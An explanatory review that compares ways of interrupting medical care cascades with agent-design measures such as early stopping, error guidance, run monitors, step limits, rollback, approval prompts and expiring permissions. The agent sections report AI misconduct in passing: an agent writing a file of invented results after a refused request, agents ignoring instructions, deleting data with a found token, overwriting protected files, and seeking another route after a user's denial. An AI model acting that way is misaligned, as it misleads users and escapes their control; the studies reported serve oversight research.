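An ECG before cataract surgery can lead to further care that costs far more than the test, so it matters whether routine tests make the operation safer. In *The value of routine preoperative medical testing before cataract surgery*, Schein, Katz and colleagues (2000) randomly assigned 19,557 operations at nine centers to be done with or without routine tests beforehand. The tests were an ECG, a blood count and measurements of blood salts, kidney function and glucose. Patients in both groups gave a medical history and had a physical examination.

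The rate of complications on the day of surgery and in the following week was 31.3 per 1,000 operations in both groups. The most common complications were high blood pressure and abnormal heart rhythms that needed treatment. Testing did not help any subgroup of patients, whether divided by age, sex, race, physical condition or medical history. The researchers also found no sign that physicians canceled or postponed operations because of test results, according to *Routine Preoperative Testing Before Cataract Surgery*, a summary by AHRQ, the US agency that sponsored the trial.

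The trial followed patients for only a week after surgery, so it can't show whether a test revealed an illness that mattered later or how much further care the tests caused.

Two smaller trials had similar results. The *3rd Guideline for Perioperative Cardiovascular Evaluation of the Brazilian Society of Cardiology* cites a review of all three, with 21,531 patients, in which complications were about equally common with and without testing, but costs were 2.5 times as high with testing. The guideline also cites a study of 440,857 cataract patients, more than half of whom still had a test. According to *Barriers to reducing preoperative testing for low-risk surgical procedures*, many hospitals continue routine testing because they treat it as a "fail-safe", apparently believing that more information makes surgery safer and lawsuits less likely.

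A public hospital in Los Angeles reduced unnecessary testing before cataract surgery. A nurse reviewed patients' records and took data on the testing to the heads of anesthesiology and ophthalmology, and the three of them then taught the staff. The share of cataract patients who had an ECG before surgery fell from 95% to 29%, while at a similar hospital without the program it rose from 86% to 94%. At the hospital with the program, it fell further the following year, to 11%. Chest X-rays and laboratory tests also stayed well below their earlier levels, but medical visits before surgery fell from 93% to 24% of patients and then climbed back to 67%. With only one hospital in each group, something else could have contributed, but such a large drop in ECGs would be hard to explain without the program.

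The hospital received a fixed amount per patient, so it could expect to save money by doing less. It lost about $42,000 in the first year because of the program's cost, but projected savings of about $67,000 over three years. In a simulation, a hospital that charged for each service lost about $88,000 over the same period. Such a hospital has a financial reason to keep testing even if its physicians accept the trial results.

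Some experts want to go further and drop the routine history and examination too. *Routine preoperative assessment for cataract surgery is a source of frustration* reports that in late 2019 the US government stopped requiring them before operations at outpatient surgery centers. The trial by Schein and colleagues does not support dropping them, since all its patients had both. The history and examination may have made it safe to omit the tests.

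### Adding context to a scan report

Deyo's examples of cascades included those set off by irrelevant abnormalities on spine images. He and other researchers tried to prevent such cascades in a trial known as LIRE, which added a short text to radiology reports on how common certain findings are among people of the patient's age who have no back pain. A physician who reads that many healthy people have a bulging disc may be less inclined to investigate one.

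*The Effect of Including Benchmark Prevalence Data of Common Imaging Findings* (Jarvik, Meier and colleagues, 2020) reports the results of a trial with 238,886 patients at 98 primary care clinics. The trial used a stepped-wedge design, in which every clinic eventually received the new reports, starting on one of five randomly assigned dates six months apart. The researchers could then compare clinics with each other and each clinic with its own earlier results.

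The main outcome was the amount of spine-related care over the next year, measured in relative value units, a common scale for physicians' services. The median was 3.53 units with the added text and 3.56 without it, a 0.7% difference that could easily be chance. The confidence interval ran from a 2.9% reduction to a 1.5% increase, so the trial was large enough to rule out all but a very small benefit.

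Slightly fewer patients in the trial received an opioid from a primary care physician with the intervention than without it (36.2% compared with 37.0%). When Jarvik and colleagues also counted prescriptions from other physicians, the difference shrank to 0.4 percentage points and was no longer statistically significant. Opioid prescribing was falling across the US during the trial, and in a stepped-wedge trial the months with the intervention come later on average. The researchers adjusted for this in several ways and got similar results, but they acknowledge that the national decline may still explain some of the difference.

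The text seemed to work much better for patients who had CT scans, whose later care fell by 29%. This analysis was planned, but it covered only 943 patients, or 0.4% of the total. Most patients had X-rays.

Smaller observational studies had suggested that the text would reduce later tests and treatment. Jarvik and colleagues think the trial might have found an effect in clinics that investigate back pain more aggressively. The trial may also have found no effect because the text addresses only one motive for following up a finding. It would do little to change the others that internists reported, such as local norms and fear of lawsuits.

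Other attempts to influence physicians through their record systems have had mixed results. *Electronic Health Record Nudges and Health Care Quality and Outcomes*, a review of primary care, found four studies that tried to reduce inappropriate tests and scans, and none succeeded. *Effectiveness of non-interruptive nudge interventions in electronic health records* found that 19 of 24 nudges in hospitals led to improvements. Only one of the hospital studies had a low risk of bias, so these results may overstate the benefit.

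### Waiting with planned checks

A physician who has found a real disease can still postpone treatment. ProtecT, a British trial, tested this in men with localized prostate cancer found through PSA testing. Between 1999 and 2009, 82,429 men aged 50 to 69 took the test. Of the 2,664 found to have localized cancer, 1,643 agreed to be randomly assigned to monitoring, surgery or radiotherapy.

Men in the monitoring group had a PSA test every three months in the first year, then every six to twelve months. A rise of at least 50% within a year, or any concern from the patient or physician, led to a review, which could end in treatment, more tests or further monitoring. A threshold as high as 50% should also prevent most tampering.

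Hamdy, Donovan and colleagues (2023) report what had happened after a median of 15 years:

| Outcome | Monitoring | Surgery | Radiotherapy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Died of prostate cancer | 3.1% | 2.2% | 2.9% |
| Died of any cause | 22.8% | 21.2% | 21.1% |
| Cancer spread elsewhere (metastases) | 9.4% | 4.7% | 5.0% |
| Any clinical progression | 25.9% | 10.5% | 11.0% |
| Had surgery, radiotherapy or similar treatment | 61.1% | 90.4% | 92.5% |

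About 29 fewer men in every 100 had surgery or radiotherapy in the monitoring group than in the surgery group, and about 5 more in every 100 developed metastases. The differences in deaths from prostate cancer were small enough to be due to chance.

The men who avoided treatment also avoided its side effects. *Modelling the lifetime cost-effectiveness of radical prostatectomy, radiotherapy and active monitoring* summarizes six years of patients' reports from the trial. Surgery harmed sexual function and bladder control more than monitoring did, and radiotherapy harmed sexual and bowel function more than monitoring did. Anxiety and depression were about equally common in the three groups, so living with an untreated cancer does not seem to have made the men more anxious on average.

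Anxiety may still have led some of the monitored men to treatment. About 30% of the group had surgery or radiotherapy within three years, often without evidence that the cancer had progressed. Hamdy and colleagues attribute these treatments to worry among patients or their physicians. Monitoring delayed treatment for many men and prevented it for a minority. By 15 years, only 24% of the group were alive and had never been treated for the cancer.

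The results are hard to apply directly to today's patients. The researchers first believed that more than three quarters of the men had low-risk cancers, but newer methods put up to a third of them at intermediate or high risk. Monitoring also relied mainly on the PSA test, without the MRI scans that physicians now use. *From Radical Treatment to Structured Active Surveillance* warns against applying the figures to men with confirmed low-risk disease, who would presumably do better.

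### Reviewing antibiotics after three days

When a severely ill patient arrives in hospital, physicians often have to give antibiotics before they know whether the patient has a bacterial infection. Treatment may continue even after tests have ruled out a bacterial infection. Someone else has often started the drug, and physicians find it hard to stop a colleague's treatment.

British guidance already recommends reviewing an antibiotic prescription after two or three days. According to *Patient engagement with antibiotic messaging in secondary care*, the physician can then stop the antibiotic, continue it, switch from infusions to tablets, change to a broader or narrower drug, or arrange infusions outside the hospital. In practice, few reviews ended with a decision to stop.

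The Antibiotic Review Kit (ARK) makes stopping treatment the default. According to NIHR Evidence's *Antibiotic review kit changed prescribing behaviour and was linked to a reduction*, the first prescription has a time limit, and within 72 hours the physician has to write a new one or let the treatment end. The rule for the review is "Stop unless I can justify continuing". A hospital pharmacist in *COVID-19 Mixed Impact on Hospital Antimicrobial Stewardship Activities* recalls that prescriptions at their hospital stopped automatically after 72 hours unless someone rewrote them.

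*Antibiotic review kit for hospitals (ARK-Hospital)*, by Llewelyn, Budgell and colleagues, reports a stepped-wedge trial of the kit at 39 British hospitals. Antibiotic use per admission fell by 4.8% a year (confidence interval 0.2% to 9.1%). The researchers had hoped for 15%. NIHR Evidence notes that use fell more in hospitals that trained more staff and built the decision into their prescription forms or software, but that some hospitals could have improved for other reasons.

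A trial in ten US hospitals used a conversation instead of a time limit to prompt clinicians to stop antibiotics. Moehring, Yarrington and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of an Opt-Out Protocol for Antibiotic De-Escalation in Patients*, studied 767 patients with suspected sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, whose blood cultures had grown no bacteria. In the intervention group, a member of the research team contacted the patient's clinician and presented stopping as the default. Clinicians who wanted to continue had to explain why and say what they planned to do next.

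Clinicians continued antibiotics for 79% of these patients, compared with 84% under usual care. Patients who stayed on antibiotics took them for about as long in both groups. The most common reason for continuing was a localized infection (76%), and in 31% of cases the clinician thought stopping was unsafe. In *De-escalate now?!*, a commentary from the center that ran the trial, Spires calls this a lot of work for a seemingly small benefit.

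Physicians can also reduce the strength of a treatment without stopping it. López-Cortés, Delgado-Valverde and colleagues (2024), in *Efficacy and safety of a structured de-escalation from antipseudomonal β-lactams*, enrolled 344 patients at 21 Spanish hospitals who had a common type of bacterial bloodstream infection and were taking a very broad antibiotic. Half stayed on it, and half switched to the first drug on a fixed list that lab tests showed would work against their bacteria. The infection was cured in 90% of those who switched and 89% of those who did not. Switching was meant to reduce the use of drugs that encourage resistance in many kinds of bacteria, and it did not reduce the number of treatments.

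An additional test can shorten treatment. The Hospitalist's *Using biomarkers to guide antibiotic duration in suspected sepsis* summarizes a 2025 trial in which physicians used daily blood tests to decide when to stop antibiotics. Measuring procalcitonin, a substance that rises in bacterial infections, safely shortened treatment by a modest amount. Measuring C-reactive protein, a more general marker of inflammation, did not shorten it. A test that helps a physician make a pending decision, such as whether to stop antibiotics today, seems less likely to start a cascade than one ordered out of habit.

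### Time-limited intensive care

Intensive care can become a cascade in which physicians add another machine or drug as each organ fails. Families and physicians may find it hard to stop at any particular point. *Harming patients by provision of intensive care treatment* cites studies in which 56% of intensive care patients over 85 died within a year, and only 26% of patients aged 80 or over had returned to their earlier level of functioning.

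A time-limited trial sets in advance when to decide whether to stop treatment. *Admission to intensive care* describes how the medical team agrees with the patient or family to provide intensive care for a fixed period, then continues if the patient has responded and withdraws treatment if it is failing. This period gives physicians time to see how the patient responds, which makes their predictions more reliable, and gives the family time to understand the situation.

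The right period depends on the illness. *When and for Whom Does Intensive Care Unit Admission Change the Prognosis*, a review of cancer care, suggests one to four days for many patients with solid tumors and a poor outlook, and up to eight to twelve days for some patients with blood cancers. It recommends writing down what would count as success or failure and reassessing the patient between days three and five.

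These recommendations rest more on reasoning than on randomized evidence. *Time-Limited Trials Among Critically Ill Patients With Advanced Medical Illnesses* (Chang, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) describes a study at several Los Angeles hospitals designed to test whether such agreements reduce treatment that does not help. The study was a quality improvement project, not a randomized trial.

Randomized trials have tested a related practice, structured support for families who have to decide on a patient's behalf. *Association of Surrogate Decision-making Interventions for Critically Ill Adults* combines ten of these trials and finds no effect on deaths (relative risk 1.03, interval 0.98 to 1.08). Among patients who died, those whose families had support spent about two days less in intensive care, but the average stay for all patients did not clearly change. This pattern would fit families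 letting treatment end sooner for patients who were going to die anyway. In one trial, more patients died in the hospital when their families had support, but the difference had disappeared after six months.

### Withdrawing drugs

Deprescribing means reducing or stopping drugs whose harm probably exceeds their benefit. It can undo a prescribing cascade after it has formed.

One method is to involve the patient as well as the physician. *A consumer-targeted, pharmacist-led, educational intervention to reduce inappropriate medication use* describes D-PRESCRIBE, in which community pharmacists give patients information about a drug they may not need and send the prescriber an evidence-based opinion. The main outcome is whether the patient has stopped the drug after six months, with another check at one year to see if the change lasts. This measures prescriptions, so even a large effect would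 not show whether patients became healthier. *Developing a PRogram to Educate and Sensitize Caregivers* describes a much larger version for people with dementia. It compares letters to patients and physicians, letters to physicians only, and no letters, with 4,814 people in each group.

*Expert-based medication reviews to reduce polypharmacy in older patients in primary care*, a randomized trial in northern Italy, also measured patients' health. Experts reviewed patients' drugs and suggested which to stop, but only one in six inappropriate drugs was permanently stopped. General practitioners did not follow many of the suggestions, and patients restarted a fairly large share of the drugs they had stopped. Deaths, hospital admissions, fractures and quality of life did not clearly change.

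Falls did become less common, which is plausible because some drugs make older people dizzy or drowsy. But the total number of drugs did not change significantly, and falls were one of many outcomes tested. With that many, one may well improve by chance.

In a German trial in patients with dementia, the measured benefit of medication reviews depended on the definition of an inappropriate drug. *Effect of pharmacist-led medication reviews on appropriateness of prescribing* reports that, by one widely used list of criteria, the number of such drugs per patient fell from 1.70 to 0.91 in the group whose drugs a pharmacist reviewed and stayed at about 1.9 in the comparison group. By two other lists, the reduction was not significant. The comparison group was small, at 45 patients initially, and more than a quarter of the reviewed group were missing from the final count.

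Prompts in the record system have been less effective. *Provider comments reveal barriers to EHR nudge effectiveness* examines a trial of six prompts encouraging physicians to follow a guideline on treating older adults with diabetes. In a pilot at two clinics, the share of care that followed the guideline rose by about five percentage points. The full randomized trial was larger and stricter and found no effect, so the promising early result disappeared, as it had with LIRE.

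For prescribing cascades, the evidence is much thinner. *Pharmacy-led interventions to reverse and prevent prescribing cascades in primary care* tested two approaches at two community pharmacies, without a comparison group. In the first, pharmacists searched their records for ten known cascades and included 24 patients. They contacted the prescriber about eight, and three cascades were reversed. In the second, they telephoned 44 patients a month after the patients were first prescribed a drug known to start cascades. Six had a side effect that could have led to a second drug, and the pharmacists intervened for two. Finding the patients who might need help took four to five hours for each approach.

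*A-I-D for cascades* (McCarthy, Farrell and colleagues, 2024) describes the design of a program to help primary care teams deal with prescribing cascades, but does not evaluate its effects. No randomized trial aimed specifically at prescribing cascades appears to have reported results yet.

### Does restraint miss disease?

An obvious objection to all these practices is that some patients will go without care they need. Most of the trials found no clear increase in harm, but that is weak reassurance if a trial was too small to detect one. The confidence intervals show how much harm each trial leaves possible:

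| Practice | Outcome | Worst result within the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No routine tests before cataract surgery | Complications | About 5 more per 1,000 operations |
| Prevalence data in spine reports | Emergency visits | 1% higher odds |
| Monitoring instead of prostate surgery | Deaths from prostate cancer | About 3.2 times the rate |
| Antibiotic review kit | Deaths within 30 days | 6.2% more |
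| Switching to a narrower antibiotic | Cures | 5 percentage points fewer |

The first figure is estimated from the number of operations and the complication rate, and the third is the inverse of the published comparison of surgery with monitoring. The cataract and spine trials largely rule out short-term harm, but ProtecT does not rule out substantial harm because only 45 men in the trial died of prostate cancer.

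ProtecT is also the trial with the clearest evidence of a missed opportunity, since metastases were about twice as common with monitoring. The metastases in monitored men may have been less dangerous on average, because more of them were in nearby lymph nodes. Of 22 monitored men whose metastases were found within ten years, 3 had died of the cancer by year 15, compared with 9 of 18 in the other two groups. These numbers are small, and death rates in the groups could still diverge later, so Hamdy and colleagues want to follow the men for at least 20 years.

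The antibiotic kit is harder to judge. Llewelyn and colleagues decided beforehand to count an increase in deaths of up to 5% as no worse. Deaths fell by 2.7% immediately after the kit was introduced, but the estimated sustained change was a 3.0% increase, with an interval extending above 5%. The researchers think the COVID-19 pandemic explains the increase. However, *Antibiotic review kit for hospitals* (2023), another summary of the trial, reports a 3.9% increase in the odds of death within 90 days, or 3.2% when pandemic-period admissions are excluded. The 3.2% estimate is too imprecise to show harm, but the small drop from 3.9% does not show that the pandemic was responsible.

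The safeguards differed from trial to trial. Patients in the untested cataract group still had an examination, and AHRQ advises physicians to order any test they would have wanted even if no surgery were planned. The men in ProtecT knew that their cancer might progress undetected and that they could lose the chance of a cure, according to *Strategies adopted by men to deal with uncertainty and anxiety*. The Spanish patients switched antibiotics only after a laboratory had identified a narrower drug that should work. In the German dementia trial, pharmacists also looked for drugs that patients needed but did not have, and the number of these omissions also fell.

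The US antibiotic trial had the strictest safeguard, a 23-item check that excluded patients with signs of continuing infection, inadequate laboratory results or other serious risks. Spires reports that the most common reason for exclusion was receiving antibiotics before the blood culture, which can hide an infection. Adverse events within 30 days were about equally common in both groups. But only 8% of the 9,606 patients screened entered the trial, and the conversation reduced the share who continued antibiotics by five percentage points. At those rates, a hospital would have to screen about 250 patients for one more to stop antibiotics.

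## Which clinical practices carry over to agent design

Most practices that interrupt care cascades have a counterpart in agent design, and researchers tested several of these counterparts in 2025 and 2026. Their experiments mostly measured completed tasks or cost, not further interventions, so they show whether a practice helps but not whether it shortens cascades. A practice counts as supported if an experiment with agents found a benefit, plausible if the evidence is indirect or mixed, untested if nobody appears to have tried it, and unsuitable if a difference between patients and agents keeps it from working.

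### Leaving out unneeded work

The surest way to prevent a care cascade is to skip the test that starts it. The closest counterpart for agents is to state explicitly what the task allows. Doing so reduced overreach in experiments by Qu and colleagues, though the size of the reduction varied widely.

An agent can also skip work at the end of a task. *Done, But Still Working* (Yang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) examined what coding agents do after their own tests pass. The main model studied, Qwen3.6-27B, ran another 18 commands on average. These made up 42% of the cost of those runs in one agent program and 66% in another. In at least 80% of the runs in the first program, the agent submitted the code it already had, so most of the extra checking changed nothing, much like a routine ECG before cataract surgery.

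The researchers replayed recorded runs, tested the code after every command, and calculated what would have happened if the agent had stopped earlier. In 386 new runs, stopping once the same code had passed the agent's tests twice cut the cost by 23% and lowered the share of solved tasks by 1.0 percentage point. They had decided in advance to accept a loss of up to 2 points, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a larger loss.

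The change in the share of solved tasks is

$$\Delta Q=-r\,u\,\delta,$$

where $r$ is the share of runs that the rule stops, $u$ is the share of those in which the agent would have changed its code afterwards, and $\delta$ is the net benefit of those changes (the share that repair the code minus the share that break it). One agent program changed its code after a pass in 40% of stopped runs and lost 2.8 points under the rule. The other did so in 10% and lost 0.3. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, later changes broke more than they repaired, so stopping early raised the score. The rule clearly saves money, but whether it is harmless depends on the agent, which makes it plausible rather than supported.

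### Telling the agent what an error means

In the LIRE trial, adding context to spine imaging reports barely changed what physicians did next. Agents respond more strongly to how a program reports an error, at least when the error is visible.

If a tool call fails because the connection dropped, the agent should usually repeat it. If the call contained an invalid value, the agent should correct it, and if the service refuses access, the agent should stop and tell the user. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) tested 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on these choices. When shown only the original error message, five of the six models in the first experiment repeated the call after at most 37% of temporary failures.

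The form that worked best overall kept the failed call in the transcript and added a new user message that restated the error and gave one sentence of guidance, such as that a retry should succeed. The message's position strongly affected some models. When the researchers removed the failed call and put the note in an earlier message, Llama-3.1-8B kept calling tools after errors it could not fix, even when told not to. It stopped in 59 of 60 cases when the note was in a new message after the failed call.

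Woo and colleagues then built the method into the software that runs the models. On ToolMaze, a benchmark with deliberate faults, it raised success on visible errors by 14.2 percentage points with smaller models and 10.5 with larger ones. Some of this gain came from agents correctly stopping rather than finishing the task. On the 24 tasks from Kraishan's *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, the method made no measurable difference. Woo and colleagues suggest that correcting one step may not change how a long task ends.

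The software had to infer the type of each error from its wording. On ToolMaze it gave the right guidance for only 29.8% of visible errors, wrong guidance for 3.9% and none for the rest. A program given the type of every fault scored another 17 to 19 points higher, so having tools label their own errors would probably help more than improving how the software infers them.

A small test with a coding agent came closest to interrupting a cascade. In the test, a data service refused the agent access. In all 12 runs with the added message, the agent made one request and reported the problem. Without the message, it made an average of 3.8 or 7.7 requests, depending on the model. It reported the problem in 7 of those 12 runs and wrote a file of invented results in 5.

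The experiments therefore support better error reporting for visible errors in open models of this size. But advice to retry could cause duplicate orders, and the experiments did not measure such side effects. The comparison with LIRE is also loose, because the agents received an instruction instead of background figures. A true equivalent would tell an agent how often a given warning is false, which nobody appears to have tested.

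### Waiting for an agent to recover

Physicians who monitor slow-growing cancers expect that many patients won't need treatment soon. Monitoring also makes sense for agents if they often fix their own errors. *When to Intervene?* measures how often they do so using ReInBench, a collection of 1,259 trajectories containing 1,403 errors. Two AI models marked the errors, and three researchers checked every label.

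Agents recovered from 659 of 1,202 errors on desktop tasks (54.8%) and 66 of 201 on web tasks (32.8%). The web tasks used a different agent program and model, so the web itself may not explain the gap. On desktop tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 45.6% of its errors and the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 65.9%, so current models may do better.

Agents took a median of two steps to recover from an error on desktop tasks and three on web tasks, but the slowest recoveries took 78 and 48 steps, respectively. These medians exclude errors that the agent never fixed. When agents visibly noticed an error, they typically did so within about one step, so most of the long delays came from fixing it.

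In trajectories with errors, task completion depended on whether the agent had fixed all of them:

| Errors the agent fixed | Tasks completed |
|---|---:|
| All | 60.0% |
| Some | 18.0% |
| None | 20.6% |

Agents are probably more likely both to recover from errors and to finish when the task is easy, so the table does not prove that recovery caused completion. It does show that fixing some errors is a poor predictor of success if others remain.

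It would help a supervisor to know early which errors will last. The researchers trained a predictor on the task and up to five steps ending at the error. It was right in 74% to 77% of cases, depending on the model, while the published counts imply that always predicting recovery would have been right in 56% to 67%. The predictor caught 59% to 75% of the errors that lasted, but about three in ten of its warnings were for errors the agent went on to fix, so a critic that relied on it would still interrupt many agents that needed no help.

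The study carried out no interventions, so it can't show whether help would have rescued the remaining runs or disrupted them. Waiting is a plausible response to reversible errors, but it is unsafe when the next action could do permanent damage. An agent that types into the wrong box can delete the text two steps later, but it may not be able to recover a payment sent to the wrong account.

### A threshold for acting

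The ProtecT trial used a fixed rise in PSA to prompt a review. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn then Bet*, developed a similar threshold for stopping an agent's run. Their monitor learns combinations of warning signs, such as repeated failed commands. At step $s$, let $X_s$ be 1 if the signs are present and 0 if they are not. The monitor then keeps a score,

$$E_t=\prod_{s=1}^{t}\frac{e^{\lambda X_s}}{1-p+p\,e^{\lambda}},$$

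and stops the run when the score reaches 100, though never before step 50. With the fitted values, $p=0.78$ and $\lambda\approx0.328$, each step with warning signs multiplies the score by 1.065 and each step without them multiplies it by 0.768. The signs would have to be present on 73 steps in a row to stop a run, and one clean step cancels about four bad ones. This resembles a physician who waits for several high readings before changing a dose, and it is far more patient than a critic that acts on a single prediction.

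In the test, a small coding model solved 22 of 120 tasks without the monitor. The monitor stopped 29 of the 98 failing runs and 3 of the 22 successful ones, a false-alarm rate of 13.6%. With only 22 successful runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 35%. The monitor saved 34.46% of the tokens, the units of text that providers use to measure and bill usage.

Chen and colleagues report that the success rate among finished runs rose from 18.3% to 21.6%. But the number of solved tasks fell from 22 to 19. Stopping a failing run does not rescue it (the recovery rate in the formula for critics is zero), so the number had to fall if the monitor stopped any run that would have succeeded. The cost per solved task still fell by about 24%, and the savings could pay for second attempts. The evidence supports using such thresholds to save money, but not to complete more tasks.

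### Stop dates and scheduled reviews

Under the British antibiotic kit, a prescription ends unless a physician renews it. The simplest counterpart for an agent is a limit on steps or tokens. In *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, Nabi, Alam and colleagues (2026) tested such limits in 5,835 runs, most with a 30-billion-parameter coding model. In the main experiment, the model had to repair 136 short Python programs, with four runs per program under each condition and a limit that allowed roughly two attempts per run.

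| Condition | Tasks solved | Tokens per solved task |
|---|---:|---:|
| No limit | 73.5% | 13,720 |
| Limit, not announced | 53.5% | 1,179 |
| Limit, with an unrelated sentence added | 60.7% | 992 |
| Limit, announced | 57.9% | 1,053 |

The limit cut the tokens used per solved task to roughly a twelfth but lowered the success rate by 20 percentage points. Much of the saving came from 136 of the 544 runs. Without the limit, these runs continued without success until they hit a hidden ceiling of 40,000 tokens and, by a rough calculation, used over nine tenths of all the tokens. A looser limit would therefore probably have kept most of the saving with a smaller drop in success.

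The unrelated sentence served as a placebo. Announcing the limit seemed to help by 4.4 points compared with silence, but the placebo helped by 7.2, so knowing the budget had no benefit of its own. A running countdown did not help either. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) seems to contradict this, reporting that without a running count of commands, agents tended to spend the whole budget exploring and hand in nothing. However, this was observed while setting up an experiment, not in a controlled comparison. The task may also explain the difference, because the agents in the experiment by Nabi and colleagues handed in a complete program on every turn and so could not forget to submit.

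No single step limit suits all tasks. In *Probe-and-Refine Tuning of Repository Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026), agents without special guidance solved about as many tasks with 25 steps as with 200, but used 2.3 times as many tokens at the higher limit. In *SceneActBench* (2026), where agents work on three-dimensional scenes, raising the limit from 10 to 150 steps added 12.0 to 27.7 points, depending on the agent.

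A hard limit also leaves out the most useful part of a time-limited trial in intensive care, which is the decision at the end about whether to continue. A scheduled review is a better match. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, built a system in which a model reviews the run from time to time and either lets it continue or returns it to an earlier state. Reviews take place on a schedule, when the agent asks for one, or both. An adaptive schedule brings the next review forward if the run looks doubtful. With DeepSeek-V3 on ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks, the results were:

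| Review system | Tasks solved | Rollbacks per task |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 67.9% | 0 |
| At the agent's request | 73.4% | 0.86 |
| Fixed schedule | 74.5% | 0.51 |
| Adaptive schedule | 72.3% | 0.54 |
| Fixed schedule and requests | 69.0% | 1.17 |
| Adaptive schedule and requests | 76.8% | 0.92 |

The adaptive schedule beat the fixed one only when the agent could also ask for a review. The percentages fit a set of 271 tasks, so the best system solved only six more than the fixed schedule alone, which could be chance. The finding that occasional review helped is more reliable. Frequent rollback did not necessarily help, since an older method that rolled back 2.9 times per task solved only 53.5% of tasks, well below the agent with no recovery system. Simulations support scheduled review, but the evidence supports hard limits only as a way to control cost.

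### Going back to an earlier state

The agent equivalent of withdrawing a drug is returning to a checkpoint, a saved copy of the agent's files and transcript. Ma and colleagues showed in an experiment that returning to the last good version helps, but they did not compare this with repairing the current version.

In *AgentRewind*, Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared carrying on from a damaged state with returning to a checkpoint. They took 50 runs in which the agent had failed the same check five times in a row and continued copies of each run both ways. Agents recovered in 8% of cases when they carried on, and in 30% when they could return to a checkpoint of their choice with a summary of what had gone wrong. The selection favored going back, because carrying on had already failed in all 50 runs. But the advantage also appeared on the full set of 82 long engineering tasks, where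 GPT-5.4 solved 62.2% by carrying on and 87.8% with checkpoints.

For example, in one of these tasks the agent had to repair a library for astronomical images and leave six deliberately broken test files unchanged. It repaired the library, then ran a program with the wrong setting, which overwrote the six files. One agent carried on and made new broken files, but they differed from the originals. Another started over each time, which recovered the originals but lost its finished repairs, and it failed in 26 attempts. The agent with checkpoints went back to just before the mistake, kept its repairs, and completed the task.

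Partial restoration can be worse than none. When the system restored the transcript but not the files, the agent had a history that no longer matched its files, and the success rate was 43.9%, compared with 62.2% when it continued without restoring anything. Restoring only the files gave 65.9%, and restoring both without the summary gave 51.2%. Yu and colleagues also found that rollback and retained lessons worked better together than separately.

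An undo system can protect the user even when the agent doesn't notice the damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) presents a file system that holds an agent's changes separately until the user accepts them, and shows the agent what each command changed. On 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8. In the other 3, the agent took the changes to be part of the job, but the user could still reject them.

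Restoring a checkpoint reverses changes only within the system that saved it. Zhuang and colleagues could restore files but not undo a network request. According to the survey *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), researchers have shown that restoring a checkpoint can even make an agent pay twice, because it erases the agent's record of the first payment but not the bank's. The survey also describes Planarian, a system that records a compensating action, such as a refund, for each outside change and carries it out during a rollback. This works only if a suitable action exists and succeeds.

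Undoing an agent's edit can also erase other people's work. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) tested what happens when someone edits a file after the agent does. Restoring the old copy erased the later edit. Merging the versions preserved it if the two edits were in separate paragraphs, and left overlapping edits for someone to resolve.

Waghmare and Sufi also rated 536 tools that agents can use. Of the 203 that can change something, they placed 115 in the least reversible class, which includes anything sent to outsiders. Sufi reviewed 148 of the 536 draft ratings with AI assistance, confirmed about half, and found that most of the other reviewed ratings had understated how hard a tool's effects are to undo.

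Returning to an earlier state has the strongest support of any practice here, provided that the system can restore everything the agent changed.

### Approval before an irreversible action

Surgeons ask for consent before an irreversible operation, and many agents ask the user before they send, buy or delete something. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a design that uses a model to determine whether an action needs approval. Sending an email or making a purchase needs approval, but typing an ordinary search does not.

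Approval helps only if the user can see what is wrong. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. In one example, a user has told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent asks to send the auditor a file named `report.csv`. The file name and recipient look fine, but several steps earlier the agent copied the full invoices into it.

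| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, user's instructions and full history | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with a summary of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from showing people more information. Whether the summary helped further is uncertain, because the interval ran from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. Even with the best display, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests.

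Unsafe requests are also much rarer in ordinary use. If one request in a hundred were unsafe and people behaved as they did in the study, the best display would prevent about 31 more unsafe approvals per 10,000 requests than the short description, but users would also refuse about 580 more harmless requests. Refusals can cause new problems, because an agent may look for another way to do what the user denied (*Let the Agent Do It?*, 2026).

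Frequent requests make approval less effective. In a replay of 1,209 harmless runs, the rules that Waghmare and Sufi tested would have triggered 1,904 approval requests. Zhong and colleagues warn that people who face frequent prompts often approve everything or turn the prompts off. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) adds that "always allow" settings reduce fatigue but quietly widen what the agent may do. Zhong and colleagues' file system avoids part of this problem by moving most of the review to the end of the task. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before (99%) with fewer interruptions.

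Approval could plausibly serve as a last barrier before irreversible actions. Hossain and colleagues tested requests that an attacker had made unsafe, and nobody appears to have measured whether approval prevents action cascades.

### Permissions that expire

Doctors can prescribe antibiotics with an end date. Developers can similarly give agents credentials that work for only one task or a limited time. If the access token that the PocketOS agent found had expired, the agent's deletion command would have failed.

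Nobody appears to have compared expiring permissions with permanent ones in a trial. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes permissions that last only as long as the task, but does not test them. The closest evidence comes from *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026), which concludes that a program can feasibly work out a separate set of permissions for each task.

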